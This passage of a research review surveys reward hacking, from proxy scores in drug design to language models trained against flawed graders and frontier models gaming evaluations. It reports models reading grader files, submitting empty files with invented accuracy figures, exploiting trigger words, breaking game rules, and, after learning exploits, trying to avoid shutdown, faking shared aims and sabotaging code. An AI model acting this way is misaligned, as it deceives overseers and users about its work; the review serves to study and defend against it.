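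Another 2026 proposal does without a baseline. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement as a sign that a reward may be wrong. The agent keeps five separate estimates of the value of each action, and three simulated annotators rate the rewards. With the settings used in the experiments, the agent chooses the action with the highest

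score = average estimated value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

Here σₘ is the standard deviation of the five estimates, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. If σₘ + σₕ = 1, an apparent value of 4 becomes 2.

The main test was a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that appeared to be worth 4. In the last 100 attempts, a standard deep Q-learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times. Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer.

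This is much weaker evidence than it looks. The annotators were programs, and Singha made one of them five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. The agent therefore received a warning exactly where the reward was false, and a designer who could arrange that would already know where the traps were. But the annotators don't account for the whole effect. In a smaller grid with one trap, discounting by the five value estimates alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4.

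An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. In the smaller grid, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, and an attempt lasted at most 40 steps. Singha's agent ended with an average true return of −4.0, the same as wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha nevertheless describes the agent as converging on the goal. The paper gives the gap between the agent's observed and true returns as 3.2, but the returns themselves, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

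The formula makes a bad action look better when its value is uncertain, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. For example, a value of −4 becomes −2 when the disagreement adds up to 1. Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that everyone shares, such as when the experts in Hungry-Thirsty all judged the conditions one at a time. The evidence for a penalty on visits is stronger, because the penalty raised the true reward in several simulators without a signal placed at the fault, but a designer must first have a good baseline.

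### Molecules that please one model

Drug designers face a similar problem, but they have no simulator that can supply the true score. A useful drug has to act on its target, be safe and behave suitably in the body. In *goal-directed generation*, a program proposes molecules and searches for those that a scoring function rates highest. The scoring function often includes a model trained on measurements of known compounds. This learned model can have errors, as did the hand-written physics model that Punch's search for carbon structures exploited.

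Making and testing every proposed molecule would be slow and expensive, so Renz and colleagues (2019) used control models, which predict the same property but are not used in the search. A molecule that really has the property should score well on all the models, while one that benefits from a quirk in the model guiding the search should score well mainly on that model. As the search went on, the optimised score rose faster than the control scores.

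In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) trace the gap more to the predictive models and their data than to the search exploiting its scoring model.

A gap can appear without any search for weaknesses. In the earlier example of scores with random error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers had, on average, a true value of half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random molecules can be overrated in the same way, and a control model with independent errors will, on average, score it lower.

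Before the search begins, researchers can compare the two models' scores on ordinary molecules. If molecules that score high on the first model already score much lower on the second, the first remedy to try is better data or better models. If the scores agree on ordinary molecules but diverge on those the search produces, the search has reached molecules that at least one model scores unreliably, and keeping it closer to known compounds may help.

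The reply by Langevin and colleagues changes which part needs fixing, but a chemist who orders the highest-scoring molecules may still get compounds that are less active than their scores predicted. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists reward hacking among the risks of goal-directed generation and says that the method's reliability depends heavily on the data and models behind the scoring function. A 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, lists "surrogate misalignment" among the persistent failures of generative design, using the term for a score that does not reflect the real biological aim.

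Control models are a weaker check than the true score in a simulator. If they were trained on data similar to the first model's, they may share its errors and give the same useless molecule a high score. A low score from a control model may also be wrong, especially if the molecule is unlike anything in that model's training data. Laboratory tests of some of the highest-scoring molecules can reveal both kinds of error.

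## Experiments with language models trained against imperfect graders

A *language model* is a neural network that writes text in response to a prompt. Even a small training run produces tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to check each one, so a *grader* scores them instead. The grader may be a set of tests, a program or another model.

Most of the 2026 experiments use a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), or a close variant. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group:

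advantage = (answer's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the grader gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. The formula uses only these scores, so a wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same advantage as a right one. If the grader accepts only one answer, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those six has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

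### Where the score comes from

Developers can train a *reward model* to predict human preferences. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Reward models typically err by rewarding features that merely accompanied good answers in the comparisons. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give length, an authoritative tone, neat formatting and agreement with the user as examples. If another language model makes the comparisons, the reward model picks up that model's biases instead.

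In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution, or run the code on tests. Researchers call training on these results *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A checker makes a *false negative* error when it rejects a right answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares answers character by character and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored solution is the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a program with a fault that no test covers. A checker that tests only the final answer also accepts a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

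For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have a second language model decide which criteria an answer meets. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the grader credits the first and last, the reward is 0.7. These graders often give credit for a criterion that the answer only partly meets. The rubric may also omit something important, and then even a perfect grader would reward the wrong answers.

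### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring over-optimisation against human preferences would require a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable weights, in place of the humans. They called its score the *gold* reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models as proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They could then check the gold score of any answer that a proxy favoured.

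They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by the KL divergence, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold score followed these curves:

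Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the original model's average set to zero. The coefficient α describes how strongly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. Each method has its own α and β. The second curve is unrealistic very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

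If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. A better proxy that lowered β to 0.2 and left α unchanged would raise the peak to 1.25 and move it to about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

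Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes while β fell as proxies grew, so larger proxies mainly delayed and softened the decline in gold score. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. A penalty on KL divergence worked only like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

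Gao and colleagues explain α and β separately. If the proxy's error were random noise, selection would favour some answers that scored well by luck, but the gold score would keep rising, as it did in the earlier example with bell-curve errors. A decline needs another cause, such as heavy-tailed error or a proxy that fails on unfamiliar answers. They think the second is the main cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in those comparisons.

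The gold reward model is also the experiment's main limitation, because it cannot show the effect of human mistakes, such as approving an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in some newer methods, which train a language model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when the gold score was replaced by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer Gao's formula.

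Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. However a developer uses the data, the average gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

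Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The data term grows slowly because comparisons give no information about answers they don't include, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as the number of draws rises. When p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data term from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

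This gives developers a rule for how far to optimise. The allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since allowing less wastes information and allowing more risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and a gold model of 70 billion weights that labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

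Much training now uses tests, answer checkers and rubrics as graders, and these often give a pass or fail. Their errors are easier to describe than those of a reward model, so researchers can introduce a particular error and see how the language model responds.

### Random error and error that a model can seek out

Suppose a grader accepts a random 80% of right answers and a random 30% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.3. No trick can earn more than answering correctly, so training still favours right answers, although the model learns more slowly. The difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.5, is called *Youden's index*, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training works whenever J is positive, with noise affecting its speed but not where it ends up, and that the model learns to give wrong answers when J is negative.

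Now suppose the grader accepts every right answer, and also any wrong answer that contains a certain word. At first almost no answers contain the word, so the false-positive rate is near zero and J is close to 1. But the model can earn full marks on every prompt by using the word. As it learns to do so, the false-positive rate rises and J falls towards zero. J measured before training is therefore a poor guide to J afterwards.

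Plesner and colleagues make the best case for tolerating grader errors. They trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a group of answers to a problem, and they made that random choice again each time the problem came up. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

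Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it was within one percentage point of that, and with 30% it was about two points lower. It dropped substantially at 40%. The formula for advantage explains why the model could learn from so many false verdicts. Reversing all the results in a group simply reverses the sign of every advantage, so if the probability of reversal is p, the average advantage is

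(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p at 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong as before and still points in the right direction.

The result is useful because developers sometimes spend heavily on removing the last few errors from a grader. But it is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Noise affecting individual answers or tests seemed to do more harm than noise affecting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, noise in individual answers or tests lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, though there were only two runs of each kind.

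Plesner and colleagues also say that their random errors do not represent the errors a grader makes consistently. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the predicted scores kept rising while the real ones fell. These were single runs, but the pattern looks like over-optimisation.

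Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the answer, and then introduced faults into the checker:

| Fault in the checker | What happened to true performance |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of right ones, at random | Rose more slowly but ended at a similar level |
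| Rejects right answers written in a common mathematical format | Rose more slowly but ended at a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are close to right | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell to almost zero |

The format rule's errors were systematic but did little lasting damage, because a model can avoid a false negative by writing the right answer in another way. False positives let it earn reward for wrong answers. When near misses counted as correct, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and because nearly all scores were then equal, the model had little left to learn from.

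The two trigger words led to different outcomes because they affected the rest of the answer differently. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly did the sum as before. Models that learned to write "python" began to produce something like a computer program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training rewarded the whole answer, so it reinforced the invented output along with the word. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's initial error rate cannot predict the damage. In one comparison, a checker with fewer errors caused a collapse, while one with more caused only a plateau.

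### Lasting errors that did little harm

Artificial trigger words are unusually easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied faults that already existed in a widely used set of programming tests. Each task has about three tests, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time, so the errors do not average out as Plesner's did. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model on the same 250 tasks using either the original tests or a separate set of about 105 tests per task, with five runs of 400 steps for each set. Zhang *preregistered* the main comparisons, fixing the analysis and the standard for success before collecting the data.

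On new tasks, the model trained on the better tests did only 0.20 percentage points better. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as negligible. Two other small models gave similar results. But the original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from the main runs and confirmed that 47.6% contained real faults, rather than just failing a questionable extra test.

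Training therefore doesn't always make a lasting false positive worse. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model had already been writing the same wrong programs. In the most common category, Zhang found 55 different wrong programs in 55 cases. A model that happens to write one of these earns a reward on one task but learns no trick that works on the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum.

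This evidence covers small models and short training runs, and Zhang claims nothing beyond them. A stronger model might learn what the weak tests have in common. Even in these runs, the training score would have misled a developer who used it to judge progress, although the model was hardly worse.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Rubric graders make errors that carry over from one prompt to the next. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, one against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one against a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both graders with a reference panel of three leading models from different companies. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific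 ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had begun to credit since the previous check. They defined the *exploitation rate* as the share of these that all three panel members rejected. Because a credit stood if even one panel member accepted it, the true rate of undeserved credit is probably higher.

| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
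|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit that the weak grader gave medical answers was undeserved, although before training it had agreed with the panel on five in every six criteria. As with the Gaia2 verifier, the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the answers that training favoured.

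Scores on a separate medical benchmark confirmed that training with the weak grader had made the answers worse. The model trained with it reached its best score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, exploited the weak grader to a similar extent.

The graders' most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only part of a criterion. They also inferred claims that the answer never made, and accepted something on the same broad topic in place of the specific point. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. This suggests that a better grader makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

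A better grader also can't make up for what the rubric omits. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original model's when they compared overall quality without it, even when the strong grader had been used in training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria were about whether something was present, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to score. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the two ways of judging disagree than that quality fell.

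### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why no method can be guaranteed to detect such exploitation from training scores alone. Suppose a checker at first accepts 50% of a model's answers, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Then 45% of all the answers are right. Later the checker accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all the answers are right. The reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 while correctness has fallen.

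The developer sees only the 0.50 and the 0.60. The prompts, answers and verdicts would be the same if every accepted answer were right, so no analysis of those records can show whether some accepted answers are wrong. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer needs some outside information about correctness, and they propose checking a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the training.

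Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful warning sign that needs no outside grader. They measured how likely the trained model was, without seeing the rubric, to give the answers it would write if shown the rubric. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is consistent with a helpful correlation like this one. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it would presumably miss anything the rubric leaves out.

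### Auditing a grader before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate the true score of every answer. Security rules allow or block a computer action according to ten features, such as who is asking and what data are involved, and the language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision.

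The true score combines *precision*, the share of cited features that matter, with *recall*, the share of a sufficient set that the answer cites. Suppose three features decide a case and the model cites eight, including those three. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1. Their standard combination, F₁, is

2 × (3/8) × 1 / (3/8 + 1) = 0.55

A flawed grader might ask only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It would give the padded answer full marks.

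The researchers first measured each grader's *selection error* on prepared explanations of known quality. This is the chance that the grader ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-weight model, which had a starting true score of 0.731, for 150 steps.

| What the grader checks | Selection error before training | True score after training |
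|---|---|---|
| Exact precision and recall | 0 | 0.871 |
| Features, but confuses some similar ones | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features, and the grader's score reached 0.940. The recall-only grader also led to padding. Both graders were *optimistic*, meaning they scored explanations above their true value on average. The grader that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage. This was because the model nearly always got the decision right, so the scores in a group were usually all equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

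Selection error alone therefore doesn't predict the result. To predict which kind of failure would occur, Arunkumar and colleagues also needed to know whether the grader was optimistic and how often all its scores came out equal in a short trial run. They could not reliably predict how large the failure would be. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, the sufficiency grader always did some harm, but the amount varied and the difference was clear in only seven. The task is also very narrow, and few real tasks allow anyone to calculate the truth.

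An audit of the grader also says nothing about which of its faults a model will come across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this for language models that grade mathematics. Some of these graders accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A model can only learn such a trick if it produces it and the grader accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two chances:

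exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × chance that the grader accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes the grader 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step, so it has lower exposure even though it is more likely to pass each time it appears.

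The model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. In all 12, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting the trick that the grader accepted most often would have been right in only six of those runs, and predicting the one the model used most often would have been right in only two. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues picked pairs of tricks for which exposure disagreed with one of these simpler rules. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and all six were correct.

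Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only accepted answer in its group, which gives it a large advantage, such as the 2.5 for one accepted answer in eight. On an easy problem, many correct answers earn the same reward as a trick. Models exploited one grader in all three runs even though it was 98% accurate on ordinary answers, but they exploited another that was 93% accurate in only one run.

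Exposure predicts the first trick but not later ones, and in several runs a trick that the grader accepted more often eventually took over. More importantly, the researchers had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training. Without that training, the model used a trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and its runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments support the rule for tricks that a model already uses occasionally, but they don't show how often such tricks arise naturally or whether the rule covers tricks that a capable model discovers itself.

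### When learned exploits spread to other behaviour

These experiments all measure how well a model does the task it was trained on. Two studies from 2025 tested whether learning to exploit a grader also changes how a model behaves outside that task.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained several language models to imitate over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a grader's weakness in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models went on to exploit graders in new tasks and, when given a choice, picked less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also behaved badly in ways unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid being shut down and giving users dangerous advice.

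These models copied exploits that somebody else had written. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported on a model that instead learned to exploit graders through reinforcement learning, on programming tasks from the company's real training. They first told the model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or in documents that it trained on. After learning to use them, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code in other tests. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with computer tools.

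When the training prompt told the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model still learned to exploit it, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not appear. The researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for what it has learned to regard as cheating becomes more inclined to break other rules, whereas a model with permission is only following instructions. This fits Turner's point that reward reinforces whatever produced the behaviour, which may be broader than the particular trick.

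If that explanation is right, some grader errors are riskier than others. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts that happened to pass weak tests. Zhang points out that they lack the element of cheating that seems to drive the wider effect, but did not test for it. The Anthropic model had been told about the exploits, so its behaviour doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. Changing the prompt leaves the faulty grader in place, and a model allowed to exploit its tests may still produce code that doesn't work.

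## How frontier models behave when a test can be gamed

In those experiments, training used the grader's scores to update the language model. When an evaluator tests a finished model, the model's weights stay fixed and it never receives its score, so it gains no reward by exploiting a flaw in the test. Even so, *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, sometimes search for the answer file or rewrite the test.

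One possible cause is that reinforcement learning against automatic graders has given frontier models a general habit of finding whatever the grader accepts. A model could keep this habit even where it no longer earns reward, like the agent that kept following the anti-expert.

There are other explanations. Instructions often don't say which files a model may use. Models first learn from text that describes plenty of people looking up answers and exploiting bugs, so they may be imitating them. A weak model may also trigger a bug by accident. If vague instructions are the cause, a clear ban should stop the behaviour. If imitation is enough to cause it, models with little reinforcement learning should do it too.

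### Shortcuts in realistic computer work

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged data set. Each kind has six steps. A model may get a single step or a chain of up to seven, where later steps need the files that earlier ones produced. It can run commands, write programs and read files, and it isn't told that anyone is checking for exploits.

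In one task, the model has to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this legitimately takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 used only two to list the folder's contents, find the grader's index and copy the IDs from it. In another task, the model has to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and saw that it never opened the trained program. The model then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

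Thaman scores honesty separately from success. One program recomputes the right answer where the model can't access it. Another applies fixed rules to a log of every command and file, and flags a run if the model read the grader's files, changed protected ones or produced a result without doing the steps it depends on. The o3 run therefore counted as both correct and an exploit.

The harder versions in the table below have more data and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts:

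| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
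| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for every model on the harder versions, where a successful honest run typically took 23 commands instead of 12. It also jumped when chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to behaviour on hard ones.

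Thaman manually checked 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but this result is compatible with missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the exploit rate of most of the models on standard tasks.

Some of the paper's figures also don't match the sample sizes it gives. Each model was tested on ten instances of each six-step task family, so a single exploit would put the rate for that family above 1%, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3%. The large gaps between models are more believable than the small ones.

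### Two models with the same beginnings

The best evidence about the effect of training comes from the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was far higher on all four kinds of work.

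This suggests that imitating that early text isn't the whole explanation, because both models had read it. However, R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3 and also lacked V3's examples of good answers, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to exploit graders or the examples taught V3 not to. Thaman therefore claims only an association.

Among each of the other three companies' models, Thaman also finds higher rates in those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. That comparison depends on how the models are classified. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as the reasoning model and is compared with the newer Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's improvement over time could explain the difference equally well. Both Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning and had no exploits on the standard tasks, so reinforcement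 learning doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate.

When models wrote out their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by calling the shortcut efficient or practical. The model that looked for an index reasoned, as a human engineer might, that this would be quicker than scanning the raw logs. Vague instructions could explain that case, but hardly the invented accuracy figures. A monitor that looked for such justifications would have missed the other 28%.

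Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit by moving the grader's files out of reach, randomising file names, checking intermediate steps and protecting the grader. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These protections are useful to anyone running an evaluation, but they don't change the model, which may still exploit a test that lacks them.

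### Games with planted exploits

Thaman says the benchmark copies common practice and adds no deliberate weaknesses, although its workspace contains decoy files. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted weaknesses so that a program could detect every use of them. They built *Hack-Verifiable TextArena* from 21 text-based games in the TextArena collection, adding a simulated file system that players could access and four kinds of flaw. Twelve models played three games in a row in each trajectory, and a trajectory counted as a hack if the model exploited a planted flaw at least once.

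| Planted flaw | What counts as a hack | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the answer | Reading it | 12.7% | 56.3%, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| A bug in the game's code | Using it | 34.8% | 50%, Qwen3.6 Plus |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% | 60%, GLM-5.1 |
| A file whose text the opponent sees each turn | Writing in it | 3.8% | 31.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

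In the word game Wordle, players guess a secret five-letter word. A version with a bug fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word, so guessing a single letter reveals the other four.

A different model exploited each flaw most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to write messages into its opponent's view and the least likely to use a bug. GPT-5.4 never read the answer file but used a bug in 28% of trajectories. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between how often they read the answer file and how often they used a bug is only about 0.1, so the two behaviours are almost unrelated.

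Chance explains part of this disagreement, because each model's bug rate comes from only about 25 trajectories, but it can't explain why GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories while five other models never did. o3, the only model in both benchmarks, exploited 11.8% of Thaman's standard tasks, read the answer file in 29.1% of trajectories and used a bug in 35%. It never accessed either file about its opponent, so an evaluator who tested it only in two-player games would have missed its cheating.

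One reason for the differences is that a model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the answer file. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. Their zero rates in the harder settings are therefore weak evidence of restraint. A more capable successor that explored its surroundings might read the file much more often, even if it were no more inclined to break rules.

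Models may also treat one exploit as acceptable and another as cheating. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that submitting a short word would break the rules, then searched for where the game stored the secret word.

### Was the model told not to?

The prompts leave a lot of room for interpretation. In Wordle, the model is told that it will be rewarded for winning in few turns and that it can use the file system without using up a turn. The prompt doesn't put any files off limits. In the two-player games, the prompt mentions that the folders contain notes on past matches, and those folders also hold the planted files. A model looking for the notes could open its opponent's instructions out of curiosity, and the program would record this as a hack.

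Roth and colleagues tested the effect of clearer instructions on five models in three games. Some prompts gave only the rules, some also told the model to follow them, and some explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less with each increase in clarity, but hacking didn't disappear even when it was forbidden, so vague instructions explain only part of the behaviour. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made hardly any difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less.

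As in Thaman's benchmark, models generally hacked more as the honest task got harder, for example when they had two guesses in Wordle instead of six. In another test, three models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Once a model had hacked, it nearly always did so again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign that it is deliberate. Repetition does make an accident unlikely, but a simpler explanation is that a model remembers where it found the answer file, so hacking again takes almost no effort.

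The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of intent. In Tower of Hanoi, a player may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The model o3 understood this rule and described its own plan as breaking it, writing that it could "cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily".

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The answer file in one Wordle game was called "game_solution.txt", and one model noticed a comment in the Tower of Hanoi code that pointed out the bug. Developers seldom label the flaws in ordinary software, so these rates could be higher than the same models would show there. They could also be too low for models that are good at finding unlabelled flaws.

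### Gaming in METR's evaluations

METR, an organisation that tests what frontier models can do, has found models using exploits that nobody had planted in its tests. Roth and colleagues cite its June 2025 report that o3 gamed 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes such behaviour to *misalignment*, meaning that a model's aims differ from those of its users. METR concluded that the models cheat despite being aware that the user wouldn't want them to.

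This is a stronger claim than the two benchmarks support. It fits o3's remark about ignoring the rules, but fits less well with the model that treated the grader's index as an ordinary time-saver. The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its behaviour.

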